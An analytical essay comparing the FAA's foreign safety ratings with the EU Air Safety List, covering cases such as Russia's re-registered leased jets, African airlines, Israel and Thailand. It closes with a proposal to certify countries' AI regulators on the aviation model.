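Before the war, Russian airlines leased hundreds of Boeing and Airbus jets from foreign companies. Irish lessors alone owned 515 aircraft in Russia, worth about $10 billion, according to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022). The jets were registered in Bermuda and Ireland. Under Article 83 bis-type agreements, Bermuda and Ireland had transferred supervision of crews and flight operations to Russia's regulator, Rosaviatsia, but remained responsible for airworthiness.

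The day after the invasion, the EU banned the supply of aircraft, parts and technical support to Russia and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end existing contracts. The United States and Britain imposed similar restrictions. Bermuda's regulator, the BCAA, described the effects in *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (2022). Its inspectors could no longer carry out checks in Russia. Spare parts for a fleet of more than 700 commercial aircraft were running short, and Airbus and Boeing could not send Russian airlines up-to-date airworthiness data. If Airbus learned that a part was cracking early, it could not send the airlines instructions for checking it. EASA's *Common Issues — Restrictive measures Russia* confirms that the sanctions override a manufacturer's normal duty to provide this support.

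Bermuda suspended its certificates of airworthiness for the jets on 12 March, and Ireland ended the validity of its own three days later. Bermuda said it could no longer be satisfied that the jets met its requirements, but it did not claim to have found faults in every one.

From 14 March, Russia allowed airlines to re-register the jets at home instead of parking or returning them, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adds 21 Russian airlines to EU Air Safety List*. A decree five days later required no proof that the aircraft had left their old register. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament that Russia had transferred almost 800 aircraft and would not give them back because doing so would leave the country without aviation.

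The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two countries, so that one regulator is responsible for its condition. By mid-September 2022, 560 aircraft were on both the Russian and Bermudan registers, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site. Russia had also automatically renewed their airworthiness certificates until the end of the year, the site reported, so the renewals are poor evidence that anyone examined the aircraft.

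Some of the jets also flew abroad. ICAO's examples include a Ural Airlines flight from St Petersburg to Osh in Kyrgyzstan in April and an Aeroflot flight from Colombo to Moscow in June, both with aircraft whose certificates Bermuda had suspended.

### What the safety listings added to the sanctions

The Commission sent Rosaviatsia its concerns on 21 March and offered it a hearing on 5 April. Rosaviatsia rejected the allegations in writing but sent no evidence and did not take up the offer of a hearing. *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2022/594 de la Comisión* (2022), the Spanish text of the Commission's decision, gives two main grounds: that the airlines had knowingly flown aircraft without valid certificates, and that there was no evidence that Rosaviatsia had the capacity to take over responsibility for the airworthiness of so many jets.

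The Commission banned the airlines that flew the disputed aircraft rather than every Russian airline, which fits its stated reasons. After the update, the list had 21 Russian airlines, including SKOL, which the Commission had added on safety grounds in November 2021, before the invasion. The Commission added another airline, I Fly, in June 2022. The transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, said then that the listing was "not another sanction against Russia", according to the European Commission's *Aviation safety* (2022).

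The FAA published much less. It moved Russia to Category 2 and gave no specific reasons beyond the country's failure to meet ICAO standards, as AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* pointed out. The FAA's announcement does not mention a visit, although the agency's rules allow it to rely on other information.

| Date in 2022 | Action | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | EU closes its airspace to Russian airlines | Invasion of Ukraine |
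| 1 March | United States announces the closure of its airspace | Invasion of Ukraine |
| 12 March | Bermuda suspends airworthiness certificates | Safety, because sanctions prevent proper oversight |
| 8 April | Commission adds Russian airlines to the Air Safety List | Safety |
| 21 April | FAA moves Russia to Category 2 | Safety |
| 15 June | ICAO notifies its members of a significant safety concern | Safety |

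In April 2022 the listings made no practical difference to a Russian airline that wanted to fly to Paris or New York. European authorities had closed EU airspace to Russian airlines and, in March, suspended the permits of 43 of them, according to ch-aviation's *EASA suspends type certificates, TCOs of Russian entities*. The FAA noted that no airline was flying scheduled routes between the United States and Russia. ch-aviation's *FAA downgrades Russia safety rating to Category 2* reported that Delta had already ended its code-share with Aeroflot.

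The listings would matter if the sanctions ended. Even if EU leaders lifted the flight ban as part of a peace settlement, Aeroflot would still be on the Air Safety List and would have to satisfy the Commission about its aircraft. Russian airlines could not return to New York with their own jets either, because Category 2 freezes flights at their existing level, which was zero. In the meantime, the EU list serves as a warning to travellers who might fly with these airlines between other countries.

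The listings put little pressure on the Russian government, since Russia had already lost the access that a bad rating takes away. In late 2025 Russia was keeping more than 700 Western jets in service with parts imported indirectly, according to ch-aviation. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Russia was asking Vietnam for aircraft because the seized fleet was falling apart.

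Part of the safety case against Russia did come from a political decision, however, because it relied on the effects of EU sanctions. The Commission cited Russian airlines' limited access to updates for navigation and ground-warning databases as a safety problem, and it acknowledged that EU restrictions had caused this. It was right to take the problem into account, because passengers are in the same danger whoever caused it. The other part of the case was that Russia chose to fly jets whose certificates the responsible regulators had withdrawn, and this was probably enough to justify the ban by itself.

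### Russia's answer at ICAO

ICAO's formal finding came two months after the Commission and the FAA had acted. The Commission relied on an earlier ICAO bulletin of 11 March, which reminded governments that operating and re-registering aircraft in this way would break the Convention. On 28 March, ICAO asked Russia how it ensured that aircraft had left their old register before joining Russia's. It received no evidence that Russia did this, and notified its members of a significant safety concern on 15 June.

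In *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), a paper for the ICAO Assembly, Russia argued that the significant safety concern ICAO issued in 2022 was political. ICAO's last full audit of Russia, in 2014–2015, had given it a score of 80.69 per cent and found no significant safety concern. ICAO had not returned to inspect before issuing the 2022 finding. Between 2020 and 2024, Russia had 1.6 accidents per million departures of transport aircraft, against an average of 2.0 among ICAO members.

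The audit score is weak evidence in the dispute because it was seven years old when Rosaviatsia took over hundreds of foreign jets. The accident average includes two years before the war, and accidents are so rare that even a weakly supervised fleet can go some time without one. ICAO did not need an inspection in Moscow to establish that aircraft were on two registers, because the Russian government had announced the policy itself.

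Russia's objection to the breadth of the warning is stronger. ICAO's public notice covers airworthiness in Russia as a whole, although thousands of aircraft there have only ever had a Russian registration or have no connection with the dispute. ICAO could fix this by publishing a short technical explanation beside the notice, and would not have to withdraw the finding.

At the request of 19 of its members, the ICAO Council decided by majority to refer Russia's infractions to the Assembly. In September 2025 Russia won 87 votes for a Council seat, six fewer than it needed, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). Such votes are political, but the finding on the aircraft's registration came from ICAO's audit programme and would be correct however governments voted.

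### African airlines on the EU list

African airlines have objected to the EU list for much longer. In April 2010, 13 of the 17 countries it affected were African, and so were 111 of the airlines, according to CAPA's *AFRAA responds to EU list of airlines banned from European airspace* (2010). Nick Fadugba, then head of the African Airlines Association (AFRAA), said that the list undermined confidence in African aviation and benefited European airlines, which dominated African skies. He wanted any such list to be published by ICAO, which he said had a record of impartiality. He preferred the American "Safe Skies for Africa" programme, which offered training and infrastructure.

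The African share has barely changed. Twelve of the 16 countries with country-wide bans in June 2026 were African, or 75 per cent, compared with 76 per cent of the affected countries in 2010. African countries make up a little over a quarter of ICAO's members.

That gap could reflect bias or weaker oversight in poor countries that struggle to pay inspectors. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare African and non-African countries with similar ICAO results and see whether the Commission bans the African countries' airlines more often. The individual cases don't settle the question. The Commission banned all Tanzanian airlines after an inspection, yet it banned only one Algerian airline despite serious ICAO findings about Algeria's regulator. Somalia and South Sudan, which ICAO had not audited by the end of 2024, have no country-wide ban. Some countries may therefore be on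 the list partly because someone examined them.

AFRAA also complained that most of the listed African airlines had never flown to Europe and had no aircraft with the range to get there. This weakens the charge of protectionism, since those airlines were not competing with European ones on routes to Europe. European airlines could still gain inside Africa or on flights to other continents if passengers avoid a local airline because of its reputation, whether or not the Commission wants to help them. Brussels sources quoted in eTurboNews' *African Airlines Association protests European Union* insisted that safety was the only motive.

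Elijah Chingosho, a later head of AFRAA, contrasted banned African airlines that had passed international safety audits with Air France, which had had 23 major crashes since 1990, three of them fatal, with 348 deaths, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. A fair comparison would divide these totals by the number of flights, because a large airline can have more crashes than a small one and still have a lower crash rate. Chingosho's point about audits is stronger, because a country-wide ban can cover an airline that runs its own operations well. The Commission can exempt such airlines, but it rarely has.

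### Israel and other friendly countries

The FAA's downgrade of Israel, a close ally, suggests that American ratings do not simply follow foreign policy. The downgrade came on 19 December 2008, after an assessment that July, and the FAA said the rating had nothing to do with security, according to AviationPros' *FAA Changes Israel’s Aviation Safety Rating to Category 2* (2008).

An unclassified American embassy cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), reports that Giora Romm, the director of Israel's regulator, accepted the letter and its conclusion. He planned to bring in three outside experts to work only on the American assessment. Earlier that month, Israel had approved measures to let the regulator recruit its own staff and manage its own budget. Globes' *FAA downgrades Israel's aviation safety rating* reports that the airline El Al wanted the government to share the cost of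 the downgrade.

Israel's friendship with the United States did not shorten the penalty much either. In May 2012 the International Air Transport Association was still urging Israeli lawmakers to pass the necessary legislation. Some 25 countries were in Category 2 at the time (IATA, 2012). Israel regained Category 1 only after an FAA review that October, as Globes' *US regulator restores Israel's aviation safety rating* reported. It waited nearly four years, considerably longer than Mexico did after its 2021 downgrade.

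The FAA also downgraded Costa Rica in May 2019 and the Eastern Caribbean states in May 2020. These cases show that good relations with Washington don't guarantee a good rating, but they don't rule out the possibility that bad relations hurt one. When the FAA downgraded Venezuela in December 2019, it announced that "the Venezuelan regime" did not comply with ICAO standards. That is an odd phrase for a technical regulator to use. It doesn't make the safety finding wrong, but it gives Venezuelans a reason to suspect that the FAA was not thinking only about safety.

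### The power to rate others

Mexican critics suspect the FAA's motives but admit that their own regulator, AFAC, has problems. During the August 2026 audit, Garmendia complained that the FAA had made itself the moral guide on air safety. But she also wrote that its assessments were neither new nor illegal, and that AFAC lacked real independence from the transport ministry. Mexican officials have since acknowledged many of the same weaknesses, so the claim that the FAA invents faults fails in Mexico, as it does in Israel.

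The complaint about unequal power is valid. A small country usually has the same legal right to restrict American airlines, but if Costa Rica froze their flights because the FAA failed an audit, it would risk losing tourists and provoking retaliation.

This inequality means political pressure can influence ratings even when every finding is accurate. Because the FAA has no published threshold for a reassessment, it might visit a hostile government's regulator early but quietly warn an equally weak regulator in a friendly country. The downgrades of Israel and Russia do not rule this out, because a list of countries that failed omits those the FAA chose not to examine.

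Published criteria and hearings limit this discretion, but the Commission still judges each case itself, and Rosaviatsia had only 15 days between the Commission's letter and the proposed hearing. However, anyone can compare the Commission's reasons for listing Russian airlines with the ICAO documents it cites. Most Europeans trust the EU to keep politics out of the list, but the governments and airlines affected by the list need those reasons more. The FAA's brief announcement about Russia gives them nothing comparable to check.

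## What the two programmes achieved and where they differ

Thailand offers the best direct comparison of the two programmes. In 2015 ICAO, the FAA and European officials all examined its aviation authority and found it weak, but the FAA put the country in Category 2 while the Commission let Thai airlines keep flying to Europe. Thailand then reformed under pressure from many sources, so nobody can say how much each assessor contributed. Many regulators elsewhere have also improved since the programmes began, but the figures that the FAA and the Commission cite as signs of success would probably have improved to some extent anyway.

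### Thailand: one weak regulator and several verdicts

ICAO issued a significant safety concern about Thailand's aviation department in February 2015, according to TAT News' *THAI continues to operate to EU destinations* (2015). Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai airlines, 50 Sky Shades reported. In June, ICAO added Thailand to a public list of countries with deficient oversight, alongside 12 others, according to The Himalayan Times' *EU keeps Thai airlines off safety blacklist pending upgrades* (2015).

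The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 late that year because of a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods (Shepardson, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, 2025). Thailand had been in Category 1 since 1997 (CAPA, *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA*, 2025). The Bangkok Post noted that the FAA's audit largely followed the checklist ICAO had used, so it is not surprising that the two agreed. Thai Airways had earlier flown to New York and Los Angeles, but no Thai airline was serving the United States at the time of the downgrade, so there were no flights to freeze.

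Thai Airways had regular flights to Europe. An EASA team visited Thailand from 9 to 12 November 2015, while two Thai airlines were applying for European permits, and found a "relatively weak and overloaded" authority. But the government had turned its old aviation department into an autonomous regulator within months, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2322* (2015). It was hiring inspectors and signing contracts with EASA for help in adopting European rules. At a hearing on 25 November, the new regulator said it would rather build a good system than set deadlines it couldn't meet.

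On 10 December the Commission decided against a ban. It accepted that Thailand's compliance with ICAO standards was low, but it saw a clear commitment to improve, and the safety records of Thai airlines did not justify restrictions.

The Commission had promised to be stricter in its first review of the list, written in late 2009. When ICAO had a significant safety concern about a country, the Commission would keep that country's airlines out until their regulator could guarantee compliance (Werfelman, 2010, *Checking the List*). But in December 2015 it also left airlines from Botswana and Lebanon off the list, although both countries had unresolved ICAO concerns. Nearly all airlines from Nepal and Kazakhstan, which had unresolved concerns too, stayed banned.

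Nepal already had a corrective plan that ICAO believed addressed every finding. The European Commission would not lift the ban because nobody had yet verified the work, and because none of the four Nepalese airlines that European officials visited met international standards. Indonesia also had to wait for an inspection to confirm its progress. So a government may be able to avoid a ban by making a credible promise to improve, but it needs proof of improvement to have a ban lifted.

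Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017 and hoped to regain its American rating by 2018, but did not do so until April 2025. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings, all of which Thailand had resolved by 12 March 2025, according to the Thai regulator CAAT's own account, *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). These findings came from the reassessment, although some news stories attribute them to the 2015 downgrade. Thailand therefore still had many faults after nine years in Category 2, and it fixed them in about four months once it had a chance of a better rating.

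The upgrade did not immediately restore any flights. ch-aviation's *FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025) noted that no airline was flying between Thailand and the United States at the time. But the upgrade helped Thai airlines within Asia. The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) lists South Korea among the countries that align their own requirements with the FAA's rating, and the Thai government's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025*, on Thailand.go.th, adds Japan and Hong Kong. A country can therefore have good reason to care about its FAA rating even when it has no flights to the United States.

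### Differences in judgement, penalty and speed

| | FAA rating programme | EU Air Safety List |
|---|---|---|
| What officials judge | The regulator, on all eight elements of oversight | The airline, its regulator or both, including their willingness to improve |
| Existing flights | Continue at current levels | Stop under a full ban |
| A well-run airline from a failing country | Can't get an exemption | Can get an exemption |
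| Published reasons | Usually a category and a short announcement | A written explanation of each decision |
| Way back | The country asks for a reassessment and resolves its findings | The airline or regulator supplies evidence and attends a hearing |

The Commission can take an airline's own efforts into account when it decides how to treat a country. In Lebanon, Middle East Airlines regularly arranged outside audits to make up for its regulator's weak supervision, and the Commission counted this among its reasons for not banning Lebanese airlines in 2015. The FAA's rules don't let an airline make up for its regulator in this way.

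The EU's penalties can also be milder than a full ban. In 2009 the Commission banned every airline in Kazakhstan except Air Astana, which it limited to certain aircraft and to its existing level of European flights. This was close to the FAA's freeze. The Commission allowed more flights in 2014 and lifted the remaining restrictions in December 2015, after EASA audited the airline and found no breaches. The FAA has no category between pass and fail, so it can't reward partial progress in this way.

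Neither programme is quick. An ordinary update of the EU list takes at least six weeks, because the committee must vote, the European Parliament may examine the measure, and translators must prepare it in every official language. The Commission can impose an emergency ban, but it had never done so by the time of its *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). EASA can often act faster by refusing or withdrawing a permit. The FAA downgraded Mexico seven months after starting its assessment in October 2020, and India's reassessment took about a year and a half.

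The Commission gave several paragraphs of reasons for keeping Thailand off its list, whereas the number of FAA findings in 2024 comes from the Thai regulator rather than the FAA. But the Commission warns some foreign regulators in private before it opens a formal case, arguing that confidential talks can persuade them to fix a problem before a ban becomes necessary. Meanwhile, passengers may fly with airlines whose regulator the Commission is already worried about.

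### The two lists name different countries

The FAA and the Commission fail entirely different sets of countries on their latest published lists. Sixteen countries were under a country-wide EU ban in June 2026. The FAA list of April 2025 includes only one of them, Suriname, and puts it in Category 1. None of the four entries in Category 2 is under a country-wide EU ban, although the Commission has listed some Russian and Venezuelan airlines individually.

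The two programmes' results differ mostly because the programmes do not examine the same set of countries. The FAA has no rating for Nepal or Eritrea, for example, because it rates only countries whose airlines seek access to the US market.

The two programmes did disagree about Suriname. On 18 April 2025 the FAA listed the country as meeting international standards, two months after European inspectors visited and less than two months before the Commission banned all Surinamese airlines. The American rating may simply have been old. Whichever agency is right, a traveller who checks only one list could be misled about Suriname.

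### Why a 90 per cent pass rate proves little

The FAA calls its programme "proven". Its main evidence is a comparison it made in 2022. Two-thirds of the first regulators it assessed had deficiencies, but by 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. The FAA called this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness" in the Federal Register. By April 2025, 80 of 84 entries (95 per cent) were in Category 1.

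These percentages describe different groups of countries. The current list includes Germany, Japan, Australia and many others with well-funded regulators, which count towards the 95 per cent even if American pressure changed nothing there. To measure improvement, the FAA would have to report how many of the countries it assessed first now pass.

The pass rate can also rise because countries leave the list. Suppose the FAA rates 60 countries and fails 40 of them. If 35 of the failures then drop off because they have no flights or code-shares with American airlines, 25 countries remain and 20 of them are in Category 1. The pass rate has risen from 33 to 80 per cent without any regulator improving. Real removals are less one-sided, and Indonesia, for example, regained Category 1 in 2016 but was missing from the list by 2025. Still, a country in Category 2 is more likely to drop off, because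 its airlines can't start new American routes.

The share of countries in Category 1 leaves out many weak regulators because the FAA has not rated them. If it had also rated the 15 other countries under country-wide EU bans and failed them all, the share would have been 81 per cent instead of 95.

The timing of assessments also makes the figures look better. Governments can prepare for a first assessment, because it follows an airline's application, and for a reassessment from Category 2, because they request it themselves. The FAA therefore often assesses a regulator at its best, and the rating may then stay unchanged for years.

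Oversight was improving around the world in the same period, including in areas the FAA does not assess, such as air navigation services. ICAO (2025) reports that between 2014 and 2024 the average audit score for these services, which include air traffic control, rose by 9.5 percentage points, while the average for airworthiness, which the FAA does assess, rose by 8.0 points. The comparison is rough, because the averages include countries the FAA has never rated, and airworthiness may have started from a higher level. Still, if the threat of an American downgrade were the main reason for progress, airworthiness should have improved more than air navigation.

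A US official quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* said that the programme had helped more than 100 countries improve and had probably done more for international aviation safety than any other. The FAA has pushed some countries to reform, including Mexico. But a count of countries that improved includes those that would have reformed anyway, perhaps because ICAO had found the same faults.

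### What the Commission's own reviews measured

In its 2009 review, the Commission called the EU list "a success story from every angle". It said some banned airlines had admitted their failings, corrected them and come off the list. Others came off because they had stopped flying and their regulators had withdrawn their certificates, often as a direct result of the ban. The Commission also acknowledged that it can list only airlines on which it has verifiable evidence, and that banned airlines continue to fly elsewhere.

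The 2019 evaluation used better data. European inspectors give each airline a ratio that rises with the number and severity of the faults they find on its parked aircraft. The worldwide average fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 in February 2018. The Commission took this as a sign that foreign airlines were complying more strictly.

About four-fifths of that fall came in the first three years, and bans may have caused part of it even if no airline improved. Suppose inspectors check ten airlines equally often, and nine have a ratio of 1 while the tenth has a ratio of 5. The average is 1.4. If the Commission bans the tenth airline, inspectors no longer see its aircraft at EU airports and the average drops to 1. This benefits people flying to Europe, but the tenth airline is no safer than before. Some countries outside Europe also joined the inspection programme, so the later figures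 may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones.

The rest of the evaluation relied mainly on opinions. A contractor interviewed and surveyed European officials, foreign regulators, airlines and other interested groups, and held a public consultation. Those consulted agreed that the list had helped to raise safety standards abroad. Their agreement is some evidence that it did, since they included foreign regulators with little reason to flatter the Commission, but they could not observe what would have happened without the list.

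The contractor also studied Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia closely, partly because they had been through the whole process, from investigation to removal. Kazakh participants said that the ban had made air safety a political priority for several years and led to an ambitious reform. This helps explain how a ban can work, but it isn't evidence of how often bans fail, because all three countries got off the list.

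The evaluation does report some failures. Seven countries had been released from the list by June 2018, while others had been on it since 2006. The number of countries under a country-wide ban rose from 15 in November 2009 to 20 in December 2015, according to a European Commission press release, and had fallen to 16 by April 2019. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the first countries affected, and all three were under country-wide bans in June 2026.

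The list is cheap for the EU. The European Commission estimated that the Air Safety Committee had cost about €2 million over ten years. Banned airlines pay higher insurance premiums and find it harder to raise money, and their countries may lose tourists. Some people in affected countries said that a ban made safety improvements harder to afford. The Commission nevertheless concluded in *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) that the benefits outweighed the costs, and it called the list a strong incentive for other countries to improve.

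The biggest benefit may come from the threat of a ban. The Commission says it has investigated many more cases than have ended in a ban, because airlines and regulators often correct their faults first. Thailand may be an example. It reorganised its regulator while European officials were deciding what to do, but it was also dealing with ICAO, the FAA, Japan and South Korea.

### What the academic studies tested

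None of the four academic studies described here estimates how either programme affected oversight scores, accidents, traffic or fares.

*Conforming with ICAO safety oversight standards* (Button, Clarke and colleagues, 2004) used the FAA's ratings as a measure of compliance to examine which factors influence whether a country meets ICAO's standards. A study of the programme's effect would instead have to examine what happens to a regulator after it gets a bad rating.

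*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to measuring safety. It compared countries' compliance with ICAO standards to their fatality rates in commercial aviation, using negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, such as deaths in air crashes. Fatality rates were related to compliance, economic output and population. The master's thesis behind the study, also titled *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013), found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, whatever the country's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

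This supports one part of the case for both programmes. If better oversight goes with fewer deaths, pushing governments to improve it is probably worthwhile. But the study doesn't test whether a downgrade or a ban makes them improve it. A country with an honest and capable government may also have better airports, pilot schools and roads to crash sites, and some of these could reduce deaths whatever its aviation regulator does.

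The review that sounds most relevant, *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents* (Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues, 2006), is mainly about the United States. The researchers began with 137 events from 1988 to 2003 involving American airlines or American territory. They asked 14 experts which had changed policy, regulation or technology, and six replied. From these replies and official records, they chose 14 milestone accidents and traced what followed each one. The review mentions the FAA's rating programme only briefly, after describing the criticism of the agency that followed the Avianca crash. It doesn't show whether the programme made foreign airlines safer, because it didn't compare rated and unrated countries.

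A falling accident rate would be weak evidence for the rating programme, because new technology could also explain the fall. By the end of 1993, a year after the programme began, all airlines in the United States had installed a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft. A collision in 1990 contributed to six technologies, including better airport radar. Manufacturers sell the same aircraft models around the world, so onboard safety equipment can prevent crashes even in countries with poor regulators.

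Accidents are also too rare to show much about one country's safety. ICAO members recently averaged about two accidents per million departures. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would expect one accident every five years. If better oversight halved the risk, the country would expect one every ten years, and a researcher might need several decades of data to distinguish that improvement from luck.

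A more useful study would look at oversight scores, which change faster. It could compare countries that the FAA downgraded with countries that had similar ICAO scores but no airlines seeking American routes. If the downgraded countries then improved more, particularly in the areas the FAA examines, that would be good evidence of an effect. Researchers could estimate the effect on traffic by comparing airlines' growth on frozen routes with their growth elsewhere. Fares need study too, since the estimates from Mexico's 2021 downgrade cover only the airlines' losses.

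### When the pressure worked

Without such a study, the individual cases are the best guide to when the threat of losing access works. They suggest several conditions, but there are too few cases to show that any one condition is essential.

For these programmes to work, a country must already use the access at stake or badly want it. Mexico's fairly quick recovery and Kyrgyzstan's slow one fit this pattern, as do Thailand's responses to different restrictions. The Thai government created a new regulator within months when its airlines were at risk of losing European flights and had already lost the chance to grow in Japan and South Korea. It took nearly ten years to regain the American rating, which no Thai flights depended on, though the pandemic and the FAA's standards may also have contributed to the delay.

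Pressure is stronger when other countries join in. By 2009 many governments outside Europe were checking the EU list and banning the airlines on it. The 2019 evaluation found that some countries still followed it unofficially. This can give airlines from a small market a reason to care about a large market's decisions even if they don't fly there, but it also spreads the damage if the original decision is wrong.

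The government must be able and willing to fix the problem. EASA's team warned that further progress in Thailand would need political backing and enough time. Thailand's government could reorganise its regulator quickly, whereas Israel was still waiting for legislation more than three years after its downgrade.

Specific findings and practical help make reform easier. Mexico worked through 97 tasks with FAA specialists, and Thailand had 36 findings to resolve in its last assessment. In Mozambique, the Commission and EASA started a technical assistance project in October 2015, while the country's airlines were still banned. The team reviewed the country's aviation laws, checked the certification of every airline and worked through ICAO's open findings. Mozambique later came off the list. A government that knows only that it has failed may spend years fixing the wrong things, or hire one of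 the consultants who advise banned countries.

For market access to work as an enforcement tool, fixing the safety problem must also restore access. It did for Mexico and Thailand, but it would not have for Russia in 2022, because the airspace closures would have kept its airlines out anyway.

Finally, someone has to keep checking after the rating improves. The same weaknesses came up in all three audits of Mexico, the first two of which were ten years apart. In Thailand, by contrast, ICAO scheduled an audit for August and September 2025, only a few months after the upgrade, which gave the regulator a reason to keep its inspectors and records in order after the FAA left.

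## A proposal to certify states for their AI oversight

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that governments adapt the aviation method to AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries whose regulators supervise AI companies properly. Certified countries would trade in AI with one another and refuse AI products from the rest. One large difference from aviation is that a single international body would judge regulators for everyone, whereas the United States and the EU each judge foreign aviation regulators for themselves. The plan remains a proposal, and it would have to comply with world trade law, which hardly affects the FAA's ratings or the EU's bans.

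Most of the twelve co-authors worked at universities or research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft. They argued that a country can't protect itself by regulating only the AI companies in its territory. A company elsewhere can sell access to its model over the internet, and a fraudster can use it to target people in any country. Governments may also keep their rules weak for fear that AI companies will move to places with laxer ones.

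The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. They expected serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, where companies do most of the advanced work, and military agreements to take longer. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but a military AI model would be easier to convert to civilian use than a fighter jet. A defence ministry could train a model outside the IAIO's jurisdiction and later release it for civilian use.

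### What a certified country would have to do

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators. It would then check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. ICAO makes the same distinction between establishing an oversight system and making it work. Trager and colleagues also borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. FATF assesses both whether a country has the right laws and whether its system achieves 11 defined outcomes.

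The proposal leaves the content of the standards open but sketches one version, in which each country would require three licences:

- Models. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would tell the regulator in advance about the training data, procedure and hardware, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
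- Companies. A company that trains models above a set amount of computing would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- Data centres. An operator with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would have to account for the chips it buys, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train advanced models.

The numbers are illustrative, and Trager and colleagues expected the threshold for models to change as training methods improved. If a company found a method that needed a tenth of the computing, it could train an equally capable model with 10²³ operations without needing a licence. A regulator would have to know about such advances to keep the threshold useful.

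Small countries could ask the IAIO to inspect their AI companies, although their own governments would still have to impose any penalties. This would be cheaper than building their own technical agencies. Six Eastern Caribbean states already share an aviation authority, probably for similar reasons.

Countries with leading AI companies would do their own inspections, partly because an international inspector who learned how a company trains its models could pass the method to a rival government. But writing the standards may also require secret knowledge. Under the proposal, the IAIO could sometimes adopt a standard on a leading state's recommendation, without being told the technical reason for it. Other countries might then suspect that the standard protects that state's companies, and they would have no way to check.

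### What an uncertified country would lose

Certified countries would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. The broadest version of this rule would bar any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. If a carmaker in a certified country designed its brakes with a model trained in an uncertified one, other certified countries would have to refuse its cars.

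The aviation programmes are much narrower. The FAA restricts flights by airlines from Category 2 states but does not ban goods those airlines have carried. A customs officer also can't tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues point to certified timber, where auditors trace wood from the forest to the shop, but they admit that software is harder to control than physical products.

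Certified countries could also stop exporting specialised chips, and AI models themselves, to uncertified ones. This would put pressure on countries that have no AI to sell but want to build some. Existing export-control groups share information and have a "no undercut" policy, so a buyer refused by one member can't buy from another.

A country would need a certificate to buy chips, but having one would not guarantee a sale, because governments would still refuse exports for other reasons, such as military rivalry. Mexico reformed its aviation regulator to reopen American routes, but a country that expected to be refused chips whatever it did would have much less reason to invite the IAIO in.

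### Making countries enforce the bans

A certificate has little value if countries keep trading with uncertified ones. In the slides *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024), a co-author of the proposal, distinguishes a basic and a strong version of enforcement. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

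An example with invented figures shows the difference. Countries A and B are certified, and country C has just lost its certificate because its regulator stopped inspecting AI companies. AI trade with C is worth $2 billion a year to A, and AI trade with B is worth $20 billion.

In the basic version, A loses $2 billion if it bans C's AI, while B shares the safety benefit without paying for it. Each would prefer the other to act alone, so both may do nothing, although both would be better off if they enforced the standards together. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

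In the strong version, A and B have already passed the necessary laws, so their bans start automatically when C loses its certificate. If A repeals its law to save the $2 billion, it loses its own certificate and B's law shuts out A's AI, which costs A $20 billion. A could safely spare C only by persuading B to change the rules with it, so the governments now need collective action to *avoid* enforcement.

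The sums are very different if B, the larger market, leaves. A's own law would then require it to ban B's AI, at a cost of $20 billion, to stay in the scheme. A would have good reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a key state could set off such a cascade, and that at most the weaker version might survive it. They also expect the strong version to need more political will at the start.

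The example assumes that the IAIO would withdraw A's certificate. If A is a powerful country, the organisation might hesitate, and the political fight would move from parliaments to the IAIO's board. The proposal suggests giving states with the most advanced AI industries a greater say on the board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, does for the leading nuclear states. This greater say may be needed to persuade powerful countries to join, but it would give them influence over their own certificates.

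Some evidence supports tying the rules to trade. The proposal cites a 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. However, governments may accept tough enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

### What the plan takes from aviation and what it changes

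| | Aviation | Proposed AI regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | ICAO | The IAIO, with national regulators |
| Who decides that a country has failed | Each destination market for itself | The IAIO |
| Who inspects companies | Mainly the home regulator | The home regulator, or the IAIO at its request |
| What a failing country loses | Airline routes and code-shares | Sales of AI and perhaps of goods made with it, and purchases of chips |
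| Whether other countries must enforce the decision | No | Yes, in the strong version |

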